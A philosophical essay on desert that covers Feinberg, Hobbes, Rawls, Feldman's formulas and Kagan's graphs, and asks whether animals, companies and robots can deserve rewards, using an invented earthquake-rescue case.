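# What Makes Something Deserving, and Whether Animals, Tools and Robots Can Deserve Things

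## What it means to deserve something

Someone or something deserves a thing when it is right or fitting for them to have it because of what they are or what they have done. Philosophers call this "desert", stressed on the second syllable, as in "just deserts". A student can deserve a high grade for good work, a burglar can deserve a prison sentence, and a worker hurt through an employer's negligence can deserve compensation.

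The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* traces the role of desert in theories of justice to Plato and Aristotle. Aristotle wanted shares to be proportional, so that if desert is the measure, someone twice as deserving should get twice as much. Modern philosophers long gave desert less attention than its place in everyday speech would suggest. McLeod (1995), in *On Being Deserving*, found that before the 1960s it came up almost only in debates about punishment, and that the whole literature amounted to a few books and a dozen articles. Feinberg (1970), in *Justice and Personal Desert*, first published in 1963, drew the distinctions that later writers have mostly kept or disputed.

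Nearly all of this work is about people. But English speakers also say that dogs, companies, old cities and stretches of coast deserve things, and some now say the same of robots. Whether they can mean this literally depends on what it means to deserve something.

### The parts of a desert claim

The claim about the student is that she deserves a high grade in virtue of her excellent work in the course. She is the deserver, the grade is the thing deserved, and the excellence of her work is the desert base, the fact about her that makes her deserving. Philosophers often write this pattern as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the subject, M the mode of treatment and B the base. Schmidtz (2008) credits Feinberg with the term "desert base".

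In conversation, people often leave out parts of a claim about what someone deserves, but they have to be able to supply them. Someone who insists that Hans deserves praise but has no idea what for is misusing the concept, as McLeod argues in his earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*.

McLeod gives two reasons not to count the giver, such as the teacher from whom the student presumably deserves her grade, as a fourth part of desert. First, after a long run of bad luck a person may deserve some good luck, but from nobody in particular. Second, where there is a definite giver, the thing deserved can include the giver, so that what Hans deserves is praise from his teacher. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of McDonald's old slogan that customers deserved a break today, which left open who was to provide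 it. A desert claim can therefore be true even if nobody has the job of meeting it. Desert claims can also be stronger or weaker. Two candidates may both deserve a post that only one of them can have, and one may deserve it more.

Most of the disagreement is about the base. An employee might work hard, produce a lot, be loyal to the firm and need more money because of illness in the family. Everyone may agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about whether the reason is his effort, output, loyalty or need. The dispute may make no practical difference for a human employee, but it makes a large one for a machine, which certainly has output but may have no effort, loyalty or need.

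Equal effort can also bring unequal results. The political philosopher David Miller, in *In Defence of Desert*, imagines two people trying to get a cat down from a tree. Both try equally hard, but one is agile and the other clumsy, and only the agile one succeeds. Miller's colleague Jerry Cohen was adamant that the cat's owner must thank them equally. Miller disagreed, and he reports that people's intuitions about the case differ sharply. Having a base for deserving something also doesn't always mean deserving it. If a student works for weeks on a paper that turns out terrible, her effort counts in favour of an A, but she probably does not deserve one. McLeod suggests that each base gives provisional desert, which other facts about the deserver can outweigh, though he admits that nobody has a principled way to weigh them.

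Feinberg held that the base must be a fact about the deserver, some "possessed characteristic or prior activity" of hers. Philosophers call this the Aboutness Principle. No one can deserve anything because 3 is a prime number or because of the age of a distant star. Hardly anyone disputes the principle, but it excludes very little. If punishing an innocent man would have good consequences, that is a fact about him, but it does not make him deserve punishment.

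A further condition has to rule such cases out. One popular proposal is that deservers must be responsible for their desert bases. Another is that the base must already exist when the desert begins, which would explain why nobody deserves punishment for a crime before committing it. The second proposal leaves a gap, since it is already true that the future criminal will commit the crime. Schmidtz rejects it for a different reason. According to Babcock, a former philosophy and policy editor at Libertarianism.org, Schmidtz thinks that people can come to deserve their talents and opportunities afterwards, by what they do with them.

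### Attitudes and treatment

Feinberg also distinguished "basic" from "derived" deserts, using "desert" to mean the thing deserved. Basic deserts are attitudes that respond to the deserver, such as approval and disapproval. Derived deserts are forms of treatment that fittingly express those attitudes. The student deserves her teacher's approval, and schools express it with an A. In a school without grades she would still deserve the approval, and a few warm sentences at the bottom of the paper might express it instead. Some recent writers leave out the distinction, while T. M. Scanlon has made it central to his account of desert.

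If Feinberg is right, two deservers can deserve the same attitude but quite different treatment, because what expresses gratitude to one may mean nothing to the other. The distinction also raises the possibility that an attitude could be fitting towards a deserver even though no treatment could convey it.

Feinberg's essay also distinguishes "polar" from "non-polar" desert. In polar cases a person can deserve something good or something bad, such as reward or punishment, praise or blame, compensation or liability. In non-polar cases a person either deserves something or does not. A runner who comes in fourth does not deserve a medal, but that doesn't mean she deserves something bad. He put prizes and grades in the non-polar group. Grades are a doubtful fit, since an F looks like a bad thing that a very weak paper deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a mediocre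 student who deserves a C, which is neither good nor bad for her.

Claims about what non-humans deserve are harder to defend when they involve the polar kind of desert. In Feinberg's polar sense, deserving praise is on a scale with deserving blame at the other end. Anyone who says a machine deserves praise for its successes should be able to explain whether it could also deserve blame for its failures, and if not, why praise is different.

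### Desert and entitlement

An entitlement is what the rules of an existing institution assign to someone, whether or not that person deserves it. In the standard illustration, a wealthy grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich, vicious grandson who never showed him any respect, instead of to a poor, virtuous granddaughter who always cared for him. The law entitles the grandson to the money, and a court can establish this by reading the will, without considering his character. But he does not deserve the money, and the granddaughter may well deserve some of it even though no rule entitles her to any.

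A person can also deserve something that no institution has promised. An athlete trains for years, making real sacrifices, and the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute. No rulebook guarantees a contest to everyone who trained hard, but she deserved the chance to compete.

Some philosophers call entitlement "institutional desert" and desert proper "pre-institutional desert". A few hold that the rules or purposes of institutions settle all desert, but this view has difficulty accounting for criticism of bad institutions. People criticise racist voting rules on the ground that nobody deserves to lose a vote because of their race, and that criticism cannot be based on the rules themselves.

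Feinberg distinguished desert and entitlement from a third idea, eligibility, which means only not being disqualified. His example was the American presidency. Anyone who is at least thirty-five and a natural-born citizen is eligible. A candidate deserves to win by being honest, intelligent and fair-minded, with a programme that is good for the country and the skill to carry it out. A majority of the electoral votes entitles a candidate to the office, deserving or not. When desert and entitlement conflict, Feinberg thought, entitlement usually prevails. If the fastest runner in a race loses because she is injured partway through, the trophy should still go to whoever crossed the line first. On his view desert is always a reason, so there is a reason to give the injured runner the trophy, but the result of the race overrides it.

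A private agreement can also entitle someone to something without making her deserve it. Miller describes two friends who swap babysitting so that each gets a night off. When the second friend's turn comes, the first owes her the evening, but it would be strange to say she deserves it for that reason alone.

### Desert and moral status

A thing has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only for the sake of others. People also use "deserve" to talk about moral status, which can cause confusion. "Robots deserve moral consideration" is a claim about status. It means that people should take robots into account, for the robots' own sake, when they decide what to do. "This robot deserves a reward" is a claim about one robot and something it has done. If a future robot could suffer but had spent its entire existence switched on in a packing crate, it would very plausibly deserve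 moral consideration, but there would be no reason to believe it deserved a reward.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) surveyed the ways in which nonhumans, natural and artificial, might be valuable for their own sake, a question one can study without knowing what any of them has accomplished. Elizabeth Harman (2007), in *Sacred Mountains and Beloved Fetuses*, argues that people's love, care or worship never gives a thing moral status. If she is right, a crew's fondness for its robot would not give the robot moral status, but the crew could still wonder whether the robot's work had earned their thanks.

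The line between desert and status is not always clear. McLeod counts being a person as a desert base, because everyone deserves a modicum of respect for being one. Andreas Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that an agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself, may merit respect even if the agent has no welfare, meaning that its life cannot go well or badly for it. Both claims fit the three-part form, with personhood or autonomy as the base. But this respect belongs equally to everything that has the feature, and nobody earns more of it by working harder. It is clearer to call it status, since it resembles status more than the desert of the student or the athlete.

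### Three rescuers

This case is invented, and none of the philosophers named here uses it. An earthquake brings down a block of flats. Three searchers go into the rubble: a paid rescuer, a dog trained to find people by scent, and an autonomous robot that picks its own route. Nobody has found any sign that the robot can feel. Each finds one survivor who would have died if that searcher had stayed outside.

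Most people would say that the rescuer deserves gratitude and perhaps a medal, but they might disagree about whether this is for the risk she took, the effort she made or the life she saved. Her wage does not show what she deserves, since her contract would entitle her to it even if she had found nobody.

The dog should have food, rest and protection from cruelty because of its status, and that too would be true if it had found nothing in the ruins. Does it deserve anything for the find? Its handler will probably throw it a ball, but a sceptic could say that the ball is only a way of getting the dog to search well next time, and that talk of what the dog deserves adds nothing to that explanation.

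It is hard even to say what the robot could deserve. The Aboutness Principle does not exclude the robot, since having found a survivor is as much a fact about it as about the other two. But *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* takes as a working assumption that whatever a person deserves must affect that person's well-being, and nobody knows whether this robot has any. A new battery would keep it running, as new tyres keep a van running. The survivor may still feel grateful to it, and one can ask whether that gratitude is fitting or a mistake about what kind of thing pulled her out.

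These cases depend on two questions. The first is what grounds desert, that is, why a fact such as having saved a life should make anything deserving. Wu (2022), in *Desert*, gives the main options: desert concerns what others owe the deserver, what it would be good for the deserver to have, or what is fitting. The second question is what kinds of things can have such grounds, and its answer is constrained by the answer to the first. If having some quality is enough for desert, almost anything can deserve something. If desert requires self-awareness, fewer things can, though chimpanzees and dolphins may still qualify. If it requires responsibility, the class is smaller still. McLeod advises listing the grounds for desert first and then checking what sorts of things can have them.

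## Desert as something owed by right

On a rights-based account, to deserve something is to be owed it. The student deserves her A because her school owes it to her, and the school wrongs her if it gives her a C instead.

Much ordinary speech treats desert as something owed by right. People who do not get what they deserve complain much as unpaid creditors do, and they call the outcome unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a taxpayer from whom the government has withheld too much money all year. Refunds go out on April 1, and throughout March he deserves to get his. He seems to deserve it simply because the government has his money and owes it back, even if he has not worked hard or behaved well.

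The account also makes it easier to settle disputes about the desert base, such as why an employee deserves a raise. Suppose his contract promises five per cent more to anyone who beats a sales target. Then output is the desert base, the raise is five per cent, and anyone who reads the contract can check both.

### Merit by promise

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes stated this view plainly in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote in chapter 10 that merit "praesupposeth a right, and that the thing deserved is due by promise". He distinguished merit from a man's worth, meaning the price others set on him, and from worthiness, meaning fitness for something. The person worthiest to be a judge is the one with the qualities that judging well requires, and the person worthiest of riches is the one who would use them best. Either may still have no right to the thing ahead of anyone else, and Hobbes concluded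 that a person without that right does not deserve it.

Defenders of the account can use Hobbes's distinction to answer many apparent counterexamples. Feinberg's honest and intelligent presidential candidate, who loses to a worse one, seems to have deserved to win. In Hobbes's terms, she was the worthier candidate, but nothing was due to her.

Four chapters later, in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explained that when two people make a contract, whoever performs first merits what the other has promised. Merit can also come from a gift, as when someone offers a prize for a race or throws money into a crowd. Hobbes generally denied that a bare promise of a future gift binds the giver, but he made an exception for the race, because a man who did not want the runners to rely on his words should not have let them run. By offering the prize he has already given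 up his right to it, and the race only determines who gets it. The winner merits that the prize should go to her rather than to another runner, but not that there should be a prize at all.

A right adds several things to mere fitness, which Feinberg (1970) explained in *The Nature and Value of Rights* with the example of a creditor. The creditor has a right against a particular person, the debtor, who has a duty to the creditor because of that right. The creditor can demand the money, complain if it isn't paid, or cancel the debt. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting in his name, can lay claim to it.

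Hobbes had already observed that it matters to whom a duty is owed. In "Of Other Lawes of Nature", chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger, but the servant does not. The stranger loses the money, but the servant has injured only the master, because he promised obedience only to the master. If desert works like this, a person does not deserve a payment merely because she would have benefited from it.

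These features suit rewards better than punishments. If a burglar were owed his prison sentence as a creditor is owed money, he could waive it. A defender can reply that the burglar is the debtor, and owes his punishment to his victims or to the state. That is reasonable, but it means that a person who deserves a reward is owed something, while a person who deserves punishment owes something.

Desert also comes in degrees, and Feinberg denied that rights do. Claims can differ in strength while people are still weighing them, but no right is more of a right than any other. If two candidates deserve a post and one deserves it more, it is hard to see how both could have a right to it. At most, each has a claim that the appointing committee ought to consider.

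### Rawls and legitimate expectations

The most influential modern version of the idea relies on rules, whereas Hobbes relied on promises. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes society as a cooperative venture with public rules that specify what people will be entitled to if they do certain things. People plan their lives around these rules, and when the rules are just, the resulting expectations are legitimate and a just society honours them. Someone who takes a job at an advertised salary and does the work can legitimately expect to be paid, whether or not he is also a good enough person to deserve the money.

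Rawls rejects the widespread view that justice is centrally about giving people what they morally deserve. *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, counts this among the most radical features of his theory. He doubted the kind of desert that people could supposedly identify before they had any standards of justice, partly because nobody earns their natural talents. His view still allows a more limited kind of desert, in which a worker deserves whatever just rules promise to people who do what she did.

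Rawls was more concerned to replace the idea of desert than to analyse the word. He could accept the objection that people ordinarily say the virtuous granddaughter deserved part of the inheritance, and still deny that a theory of justice should use the idea. His critic Robert Nozick also built his theory of just holdings on entitlement and, as Babcock points out, took his senses of "desert" and "entitlement" from Feinberg.

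### Actual rules and ideal rules

If institutions are to explain what it is to deserve something, and not just replace the idea, the theory has to be stated more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two versions. Let S be the deserver, D the thing deserved and B the desert base. According to the actual-rule theory, the claim that S deserves D because of B is justifiable if and only if there is a social institution I such that:

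1. I exists in S's society;
2. S is governed by I;
3. the rules of I give D to those who have B; and
4. S has B.

The ideal-rule theory keeps the last two conditions and changes the others. The institution need not exist, but it must be possible, it would have to be ideal for S's society, and S would have to fall under it.

Almost all philosophers reject the actual-rule theory. If a slave-holding society's rules require strong, healthy slaves to work in the cotton fields without pay, such a slave meets all four conditions, so the theory implies that he deserves to do that work unpaid. The theory also fails where there are no suitable rules, as with the athlete whose competition the organisers cancelled, or a decent man who deserves some good luck after a run of misfortunes.

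The ideal-rule theory can avoid the first result if no ideal institution includes slavery, which depends on what "ideal" means. If an ideal institution is one that gives people what they deserve, the theory is circular. If it is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and that institution happened to be harsh, it would still determine what people deserve, even in a society that had never adopted it.

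The theory also goes wrong in cases that involve nothing harsh. Suppose the best possible figure-skating rules require a seven-minute free programme, six minutes of required figures, and a team uniform of full-length trousers and a matching long-sleeved shirt. The actual rules are slightly different but perfectly reasonable. Nancy follows them, skates beautifully and wins. The ideal rules would not give her the medal, so the theory implies that nobody can justify her claim to deserve it. The actual-rule theory gets this case right. The ideal-rule theory does better with the athlete, since ideal rules might well guarantee a contest to people who have trained for one, though nobody has written those rules or knows what else they would contain.

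A defender can combine the two theories, as Rawls suggests, and count only existing rules that are just. The slave code then doesn't count, and Nancy keeps her medal. This isn't circular as long as one can explain justice without using desert, and Rawls thought he could. He derived his principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. But probably no real society has fully just rules, and if desert requires them, nobody deserves anything. A defender will have to accept rules that are just enough and say how much injustice invalidates an expectation.

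The athlete needs a different reply. According to *Rules and Justice*, rules alone are enough to make desert relevant, because people who act on legitimate expectations do not deserve to have them disappointed. Hobbes's remark about the race might also be stretched to cover her, since organisers who announce a competition and watch people train for it for years can hardly treat the announcement as idle talk. But neither argument helps an athlete who trained for an event she only hoped somebody would hold, or the unlucky man, who had no grounds to expect anything. A defender could insist that it would merely be good for him to have some luck, but on a value-based account, his deserving it consists in that goodness.

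The account can also drop the link with institutions and keep the link with rights. Feinberg thought that people have moral rights as well as legal ones. Someone has a moral right when others should recognise her claim under moral principles, though not necessarily under legal rules. Deserving something would then mean having a valid claim to it, whether the claim comes from a promise, a just rule or a moral principle. The slave has a moral right to his freedom even where slavery is legal, and Nancy has a right under the rules that she followed. The unlucky man is still a problem, since nobody owes him good luck. But this is the strongest form of the account, and the cases of bad or missing institutions do little to weaken it.

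### A world without rights

Feinberg asks the reader to imagine Nowheresville, a world much like this one except that nobody, or hardly anybody, has rights. He makes it as pleasant as he can, with people who are kind, compassionate and generous, perhaps more so than real people.

Next he adds duties, but only ones that nobody can claim as their due. A motorist in Nowheresville must stop at a red light because the law requires it, but he does not owe this to the other drivers. If he runs into another driver's car, that driver has no grievance against him. People there also have duties of charity, which even in the real world give no particular beggar or good cause a right to a donation.

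Nowheresville even has contracts, promises and marriages, but every duty they create is owed to God or to a sovereign, who holds all the rights. Feinberg took the idea from Hobbes, whose subjects have no rights against their ruler. Feinberg compared this arrangement to the attitude of a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy is happy to apologise to his father but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother was someone he could wrong.

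Feinberg thought that desert could still exist in such a world. If a servant there does splendid work, it is fitting for his master to reward him, much as applause is fitting after a good performance. The servant deserves the reward but has no right to it, so he has no complaint if the master gives him nothing, and he should be grateful if the master does reward him. Teachers in Nowheresville usually give good students good grades, and judges usually give prizes to the best contestants, but nobody feels wronged when they fail to.

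An employee has a contractual right to her wages and can go to court for them. If she does far more than the contract requires, on her own initiative, her employer owes her nothing further. She still deserves a bonus, though she cannot demand one, and a decent employer may see that giving it would be very appropriate.

If Feinberg is right that the employee deserves the bonus without having a right to it, desert is not the same thing as having a right. Someone who agrees with Hobbes could reply that she is only worthy of the bonus and does not strictly deserve it. But Hobbes came close to conceding the point in *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where he wrote that merit that does not come from a covenant "is not due by Justice; but is rewarded of Grace onely". That is very nearly what Feinberg says about the servant. Even if we call the employee's merit worthiness, it differs from fitness for a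 post because it depends on what she has done. It also has the other features of desert, including a base and a suitable reward, except that no one owes it to her.

Feinberg's example of tipping gives some support to the view that desert is a kind of right, but it also counts against treating the two as the same. A tip was originally a gratuity, something extra for zealous service that the customer was free to withhold. New York taxi drivers, Feinberg observed, think that a driver who has earned his tip has a right to it. Feinberg thought they had a point, and that the weak sense of desert tends to produce a stronger one, in which deserving something is the basis of a right to it. But if the driver has a right to the tip because he deserves it, his desert explains the right and so can't be the same thing as the right.

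On Feinberg's view, Nowheresville mainly lacks the activity of claiming. Its people may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they never demand it as their due. Feinberg thought this a serious loss because being able to make claims lets people look each other in the eye as equals. He suggested that what people call human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert claims. He also thought that someone with no notion of her rights would lack the minimal self-respect that makes a person worthy of love and esteem.

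This last step is open to doubt. *Claims and self-respect*, teaching notes from Pomona College, asks why being able to criticise would not be enough. The unrewarded servant could tell his master to his face that he was mean and ungrateful. He still could not demand the reward or let his master off, so Feinberg seems right about what rights add. But it is less clear that the servant needs those powers to respect himself.

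### Non-humans as holders of rights

If desert is a matter of rights, then a non-human deserves exactly what rules or promises can assign to it. A company, for example, is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If a construction company finishes a bridge on time and the city refuses to pay, the company still has a right to its fee. On the rights-based account, it literally deserves the money, as a bricklayer deserves his wages, even though a company has no experiences and will not enjoy being paid.

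The city owes the fee to the company, not to its shareholders, even if they seem to be the ones who deserve it. A shareholder could not collect a share of the fee from the city, and selling her stock would not affect the company's right to it.

So the account does not require a deserver to have feelings or character, or to have made an effort, but it has the problem of requiring almost nothing else either. Suppose a legislature gives every parking meter a right to a fresh coat of paint in spring. The law would be silly but not obviously unjust, so Rawls's condition would not exclude it. On this account, the parking meters would therefore deserve their paint.

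A defender of this view needs to say what can hold a right, because the answer determines which things can be deserving. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, argues that rights are grounded in interests and get their value from the value of well-being. On this account, parking meters have no rights because they have no interests, but that reason doesn't exclude dogs, which do have interests. A company has no well-being apart from that of people, so its rights would matter only for what they do for its owners, staff and customers.

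Hobbes held that nobody can make a covenant with an animal, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept or transfer a right. On that view a dog could never merit anything by contract, though a company could, since its directors can accept an offer for it. But a deserver may not have to be a party to the agreement. In Feinberg's example of life insurance, the company makes its promise to the customer, but his widow has a right to the money after he dies. If two people can create a right for a third, they could perhaps create one for a dog.

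A rule about how to treat a thing need not give that thing a right. Feinberg remarks that a duty to treat another person's property well is owed to the owner, not to the property. For example, a service contract might require a technician to replace a robot's battery every year. If the owner can cancel the visit and nobody else has grounds to object, the right belongs to the owner, and on this account the robot does not deserve the battery.

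### What the rescuers are owed

The paid rescuer who went into the collapsed building deserves her wage because her contract entitles her to it. If the city had promised a medal to anyone who brought out a survivor, she would deserve that too, just as the runner in Hobbes's example merits the prize. If the city had promised nothing, a medal would be a gift, however well it suited what she did.

On the actual-rule theory, the rescue dog deserves a comfortable retirement if the rescue service's rules provide for one and give that right to the dog rather than its handler. Without such a rule, the ball it gets for the find is only a treat. The robot deserves nothing, since any reward would go to its owner. If a law made robots legal persons and a rule then assigned rewards to them, the robot would deserve one even though the robot itself had not changed.

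On a strict rights-based account, none of the three deserves the survivors' gratitude. Hobbes thought that people ought to be grateful, but he treated ingratitude as a different failing from injustice because ingratitude breaks no covenant. The paid rescuer has no right to demand thanks, so the account implies that she doesn't deserve them from the man she pulled from the rubble, which is very hard to believe.

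## Desert as a matter of what is good or fitting

On a value-based account, desert is a matter of how good it is that someone has a certain thing. If the paid rescuer deserves the survivor's gratitude, it is better that she has it than that she doesn't, whether or not she could demand it. Her having it is also supposed to have intrinsic value, which means it is good in itself, apart from anything it leads to.

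W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher, supported the idea by comparing two worlds that contain the same amount of happiness, as Wu describes. In one, the saints are happy and the sinners are unhappy, and in the other, the sinners have all the happiness. Almost everyone judges the world with happy saints to be better. The total amount of happiness can't explain this, because it is the same in both. Rights don't seem to explain it either, since we can suppose that nobody has promised the saints anything.

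Most philosophers who have worked out the account in detail assume that people deserve a certain level of welfare over their whole lives. They also assign numbers to the welfare someone has and the welfare he deserves. Nobody knows how to measure either, but putting numbers in a formula is a good way to find out what a theory implies.

### Multiplying by desert

In a theory that ignores desert, the value of a world can be the sum of everyone's welfare. Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. On this theory, a world where each has 25 is no better than one where Smith has 50 and Jones has nothing. Rawls criticised utilitarianism for this indifference to distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Feldman hoped to answer this criticism by adjusting the value of welfare for desert.

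The simplest adjustment is to multiply:

contribution to the value of the world = welfare × deserved welfare

If Smith deserves 10 units, Jones deserves 20, and neither has any, then giving 10 units to Smith adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the value of the world, while giving them to Jones adds 10 × 20 = 200. The units are worth the same to either man, but they add more value to the world when they go to the more deserving one, which seems right so far.

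But suppose instead that Jones already has 100 units, five times what he deserves, while Smith still has none. Giving Smith 10 units would again add 100, and giving them to Jones would again add 200. So the formula favours Jones, even though the 10 units would give Smith exactly what he deserves. It goes wrong because it multiplies every unit Jones gets by 20, however many he already has.

Multiplying what each man receives by what he deserves doesn't answer Rawls either, because equal and unequal shares can have the same total value. If both men deserve 25 units, giving 25 to each is worth 25 × 25 twice, or 1,250. Giving all 50 to Smith is worth 50 × 25, which is also 1,250.

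### Measuring the fit

A better formula takes account of how close people are to what they deserve:

contribution = welfare − distance between welfare and deserved welfare

The distance is never negative, whether someone has too much or too little. The table applies both formulas to the case where Jones starts with 100 units and Smith with none. Smith's contribution comes first in each sum.

| Option | Multiplier formula | Fit formula |
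|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | −10 + 20 = 10 |
| Give 10 units to Smith | 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Give 10 units to Jones | 0 + 2,200 = 2,200 | −10 + 20 = 10 |

The fit formula favours Smith, as it should. Giving Jones 10 more units makes no difference, because each unit raises his welfare by one and also takes him one unit further from what he deserves. Below the deserved level, each extra unit counts twice, as welfare and for closing the gap. Above that level, extra units add nothing, so nobody can contribute more than he deserves. The formula also gives Feldman an answer to Rawls. If Smith and Jones each deserve 25, equal shares are worth 50, but giving everything to Smith is worth 0, because Smith contributes 25 and Jones contributes −25.

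The formula still has faults. Eric Carlson thinks that equal shares should be best when there is a fixed amount of welfare to divide among equally deserving people. But suppose two people each deserve 10 units and only 10 are available. The formula gives a total of 0 whether each person gets five units or one person gets all 10.

The formula also has an odd result for people who deserve to suffer. Someone who deserves −10 and has −10 contributes −10. If he has 50 instead, he contributes 50 − 60, which is again −10. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer the suffering he deserves to a long and happy life.

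### Kagan's graphs

Shelly Kagan has worked out the structure of desert in more detail than anyone else, mostly using diagrams. *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005) begins with a factory explosion that has injured two workers, Amos and Boris. They are in equal pain, and there is one dose of painkiller, which neither of them owns. If nothing else distinguishes them, it seems fair to toss a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion by carelessly leaving a sparking mechanism on, most people think Amos should have the dose. Kagan calls this view "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from Feinberg. On this view, Boris has lower priority, but relieving his pain still matters, so if there were two doses, it would be best to give one to each man.

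Fault and the good that help can do both come in degrees. Kagan accounts for both by discounting the gains of people who are at fault. In his example, Larry's gains are discounted by 20 per cent, and those of Tom, who is more culpable, by 40 per cent. If a helper can give 10 units of welfare to Larry or 15 to Tom, Larry's gain counts as 8 and Tom's as 9, so it is better to help Tom despite his greater fault. Kagan also expresses the discounts as culpability multipliers of 0.8 for Larry, 0.6 for Tom and 1 for someone blameless.

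Moderates, in Kagan's terms, think that nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious. They can accept any multiplier above zero, and perhaps zero for the very worst people. Retributivists think that some people deserve to suffer, so they need negative multipliers. Kagan imagines a vicious man called Dorian with a multiplier of −0.3. Every unit of welfare Dorian loses makes the world 0.3 units better from the standpoint of desert. The multiplier stays the same however much he suffers, so more suffering would always be better. Even retributivists should reject that, because at some point Dorian will have suffered as much as he deserves.

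Kagan therefore replaces the straight line with a mountain. The horizontal axis of his graph shows a person's welfare, and the vertical axis shows how good it is, from the standpoint of desert alone, that the person has that much. The peak is at the level of welfare the person deserves, and the value falls on both sides. Dorian's peak is to the left of zero, because he deserves some suffering, and a saint's is far to the right. Moderates can accept the mountains too, as long as no peak is to the left of zero.

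The mountains also can't all be the same shape. Suppose either a saint or a sinner must get 10 units less than they deserve. It seems better for this to be the sinner, so the saint's mountain has to be steeper on the side of too little. If one of them must get 10 units more than they deserve, it seems less bad for this to be the saint, so her mountain has to be gentler on the side of too much. Kagan calls this "bell motion", because the mountains swing like a bell as people become more virtuous.

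He also thinks the slopes should get steeper further from the peak. In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Neil Feit and Stephen Kershnar give the example of two people who deserve 10 units each, but one has 8 and the other has 2. Two more units would do more good for the person with 2. Curved slopes would make Carlson's equal shares best, because the loss from moving one person further from the peak would outweigh the other's gain.

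Feit and Kershnar disagree with Kagan about good people who have more than they deserve. They think extra welfare for such a person still improves the world, though by less and less, so her curve rises towards a ceiling and never peaks. But their vertical axis measures something different from Kagan's. His leaves out any value that welfare has apart from desert, while one of the two thinks theirs partly reflects that value and the other doesn't. On that reading, they could agree with Kagan that the extra welfare is a little worse as far as desert goes, and still be glad that a good person has it.

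### Punished sinners and rewarded saints

Ross's two worlds differ in whether people have what they deserve. A harder comparison is between two worlds where everyone has what they deserve. One contains a hundred sinners who each deserve and have −10 units, and the other contains a hundred saints who each deserve and have 10. The world of saints is surely better.

The multiplier formula rates the two worlds equally, because −10 × −10 and 10 × 10 are both 100. A theory that counted only how close people are to what they deserve would also rate them equally, since everyone in both worlds gets exactly what they deserve. Ingmar Persson found both ideas in Feldman's work and distinguished them, calling the multiplier the "merit idea" in contrast to the idea of fit. The fit formula combines closeness with welfare itself, so it gives −10 for each sinner and 10 for each saint, and rates the saints'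 world much higher.

On Kagan's graphs, the answer depends on how high the peaks are, which he leaves open. They might all be equally high, so that it is equally important for everyone to get what they deserve. They might all be at zero, so that giving people what they deserve only removes something bad. Or they might be higher for people who deserve a lot of happiness or a lot of suffering. Hurka (2003), in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, defends a version of the last view, on which someone twice as virtuous or twice as vicious has a peak twice as high. He thinks that if we could give either a saint or a slightly virtuous person their ideal reward, it would be better to give the saint theirs.

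On Hurka's view, a very wicked person's deserved pain could be as good, in terms of desert, as a saint's deserved happiness. But he adds the value of a combination to the values of its parts. Vice and pain are both bad, even when it is good that they occur in the same life. A world of happy saints is still much better overall than a world of wicked people in pain, because virtue and happiness are good in themselves. The comparison shows that desert can't be the only thing that makes a world good, which few defenders of the account need to deny.

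### What other people have

Kagan thinks that how good it is for a person to have a certain level of welfare depends on how she is doing compared with others, as well as on what she deserves. Suppose that Bertha is much more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves, but Alfred has more than either of them deserves, and nobody can take it away. Raising Bertha's welfare would take her past her peak, but there seems to be something in favour of it, because she deserves to be better off than Alfred.

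The most popular explanation is that people's welfare should stand in the same ratio as what they deserve. Kagan gives a case where this goes badly wrong. A deserves −10 and B deserves 20, so B should have two units of happiness for every unit that A suffers. If A suffers only 5, then B should have 10. A virtuous person should therefore have half of what she deserves because a vicious one got off lightly.

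Kagan prefers to compare how far each person falls below the peak on the vertical axis. Comparative desert is satisfied when both have too much or both have too little, and the drop in value is the same for each. If A has more than he deserves, B should also have more than she deserves, by enough to produce an equal drop.

Views like this imply that making someone worse off can be an improvement in one respect, even if nobody benefits. Feit and Kershnar reject them for this reason. They imagine two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, stranded on separate islands. Each deserves 20 units, but Sebastian has 8 and Thomas has 4. An infection costs Sebastian part of his hand and brings him down to Thomas's level. If this were an improvement in one respect, the loss would be worse overall in a world where Thomas had never existed. Feit and Kershnar think it would be just as bad either way.

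Hurka accepts levelling down and has argued from a case in which courts execute every black murderer who deserves it but only some of the white ones. Feit and Kershnar agree that the pattern makes the outcome worse, but they attribute this to racism. They imagine jurors who, without anyone noticing, are harsher on good-looking murderers, a pattern that gives a much weaker reason to abolish the death penalty. This is a good reply, though it may only show that comparisons matter less than Hurka thinks. Kagan himself allows that other considerations can outweigh comparisons.

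### Fittingness as a third option

Desert might be a matter of what fits, as grief fits a funeral and admiration fits courage, rather than a right or an amount of value. Feinberg's basic deserts are attitudes that fit their objects in this way. In *Social Justice* (1976), Miller connected desert with what he called appraising attitudes, such as admiration, approval and gratitude. Geoffrey Cupit applied the idea to justice in *Justice as Fittingness* (1996).

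We can admire someone only for something she is or has done, and she can deserve something only for the same kind of reason. Miller thought the same facts could be reasons for both, and that without attitudes like admiration people ["would not and could not use the concept of desert"](#).

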